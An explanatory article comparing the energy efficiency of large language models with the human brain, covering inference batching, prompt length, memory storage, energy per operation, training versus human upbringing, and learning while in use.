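With these numbers, a model serving one person uses more than twice as much energy per word as a brain, but it uses less than a brain once three people share it. The H100 that Abreu and colleagues tested used about 10 joules a token for one user, even though its model had only 370 million weights. Most of the energy that more users could have shared probably went to powering an underused chip.

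In Olin-Ammentorp's data, larger batches save energy only up to a certain size, but each user's wait between tokens keeps growing beyond it. A service therefore can't offer its highest speed and its lowest energy use at the same time. OpenAI and Cerebras gave no energy figures when they announced a speed of 750 tokens a second.

The benefit of batching also shrinks when prompts are long. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) had models on Nvidia chips write 10 tokens after prompts of different lengths. With 512-token prompts, serving a single user took 6.31 times as much energy per token as serving a batch of 16. With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, it took only 1.17 times as much. Fitting the formula to these ratios puts k at about nine times m for the short prompts and less than a fifth of m for the long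 ones. Reading a prompt is separate work for each user, so longer prompts raise m.

Long conversations also add data that must be stored and read separately for each user. A model keeps a record of every earlier token and rereads it for each new one. Patel and Singh calculate that for Llama 3 8B, one user's record takes about half a gigabyte after 4,000 tokens and would take 17 gigabytes after 128,000, more than the 16 gigabytes of the model's weights.

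Short answers use more energy per token for a similar reason. When Vellaisamy and colleagues ran a model with about a billion weights on an H200 chip, with 16 users and prompts of 4,000 tokens, it used 7.46 joules per token when writing 10 tokens and 0.72 when writing 512. Their totals imply about 69 joules per user for reading the prompt and starting up, and 0.6 for each token after that. Even the lower figure is nearly twice the estimate for the 120-billion-weight model, so how an operator runs a chip can affect energy use more than the size of the model does.

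### Energy per operation

Olin-Ammentorp made a second comparison that does not depend on language. He multiplied the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by an average of 0.7 spikes a second and divided by 20 watts:

10¹⁴ × 0.7 / 20 = 3.5 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt

The lower and higher synapse counts give 3.5 trillion and 35 trillion operations per joule, or 0.29 and 0.029 picojoules per operation. These figures depend on the firing rate as much as on the number of synapses. At the 0.16 spikes a second that Lennie calculated from the cortex's energy supply, the range would fall to 0.8–8 trillion operations per joule.

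He compared this range with 170 AI chips and systems. Most fell below 3.5 trillion operations per second per watt, but some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers came close to that figure or passed it. Katti and colleagues list the H100 at 5.65 trillion, but that figure relies on Nvidia's assumption that some of the weights are zero. Without it, the figure is about 2.8 trillion. Nvidia's newer B200 does about 9 trillion with 4-bit numbers, according to the company's specifications, and those numbers are about as precise as a synapse.

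Olin-Ammentorp expects the remaining gap to close within about a decade if current trends continue. But if digital chips level off at the 0.1 picojoules per operation that Katti and colleagues predict (10 trillion operations per second per watt), they will remain more efficient than the low estimate for the brain but never reach the high one.

These are peak rates, and a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The estimate of 0.37 joules per token for 120 billion weights works out to 3.1 picojoules per weight, or about 0.3 trillion operations per second per watt. That is less than a tenth of the lower estimate for the brain.

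A model can still use less energy per word because it does far fewer operations, not because each operation uses less energy. If its neurons fire 0.7 times a second on average, the brain performs between 2 × 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations in the time it takes to say a word. A model with 120 billion weights that uses each weight once per token performs about 1.6 × 10¹¹ operations per word, 130 to 1,300 times fewer. Much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with speech, so the model's method may not be that much more efficient.

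### Storage

The brain has far more memory than any single chip. Olin-Ammentorp multiplied the number of synapses by 4.7 bits, an estimate of how much information the strength of one synapse can hold, which gives 59 to 590 terabytes. The largest of the 170 systems held 288 gigabytes, 200 to 2,000 times less. Storing the brain's total would take the main memory of 740 to 7,400 H100 chips, and 740 of them would draw about 500 kilowatts at full load.

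The 4.7-bit figure is based on the range of synapse sizes. It leaves out other properties that might store information, such as how likely a synapse is to release transmitter. It is also a capacity, not the amount of knowledge in a particular brain, since many synapses may hold the same information or information used for tasks like balance.

A person who learned deliberately at Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day would take in about 0.7 gigabytes by the age of 25, about 1/90,000 of the lower estimate of the brain's storage capacity. The brain also learns unconsciously from everything it sees, but Zheng and Meister argue that this adds little information. They cite kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex adapted to a narrower range of angles. Describing that change takes only about 2 bits.

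But that calculation covers only the general statistics of a scene, and a brain probably needs many more bits to set up the wiring that uses those statistics. The storage figures therefore don't determine how large a model has to be.

### Training and upbringing

A person is ready to do skilled work after about 25 years. Olin-Ammentorp counts all the energy the body uses in that time, at 100 watts, as energy for learning, because the body gathers the experience. The total is 22 megawatt-hours, about the same as his estimate for training a model with 10 billion weights. The brain alone, at 20 watts, uses 4.4 megawatt-hours.

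Patel and Singh cite an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, which equals the energy used in 59 human upbringings if the whole body is counted, or 290 if only the brain is. Public estimates suggest that GPT-4 took about 30 times as much computing as GPT-3, although newer chips use less energy per operation. These figures leave out both the energy people spent writing the training text and the evolution that prepared the human brain to learn.

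The comparison between training a model and raising a person changes when the energy is divided by the number of words each goes on to produce. Someone who speaks 10,000 words a day for 50 years after growing up says about 180 million words, so the energy used in their upbringing comes to about 430 joules per word. GPT-3's training energy falls to the same figure per word once the model has written 11 billion words, or about 1,000 words for each of 11 million users. A model with few users would not write enough words to reach that figure. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) reports that in large deployments, running models now takes more energy than training them.

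### Learning while in use

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model can immediately use new facts that a user puts in the prompt, but it has to reread its record of them for every token it writes, and it loses them when the conversation ends. Operators can store notes in a database and feed them back in, which helps the model look things up but doesn't change its skills.

Updating the weights takes a lot of computation because the usual method adjusts all of them, and because training on new material alone makes a network lose some of what it had learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Engineers have tried protecting important weights or mixing old examples with new ones, but Olin-Ammentorp finds no method that updates a large model efficiently and automatically selects which weights to change.

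A brain learns while it works, changing mainly the synapses involved in each experience. During sleep, the hippocampus, a region that forms new memories, replays recent events so that the cortex can absorb them without overwriting older knowledge. A brain serves one person, so its fixed energy use is not shared among many users.

A robot or a hearing aid often has to serve one user on little power in changing surroundings. Olin-Ammentorp advises neuromorphic engineers to focus on dense, cheap memory and on-device learning, because chip companies are already working hard on making multiplication more efficient.
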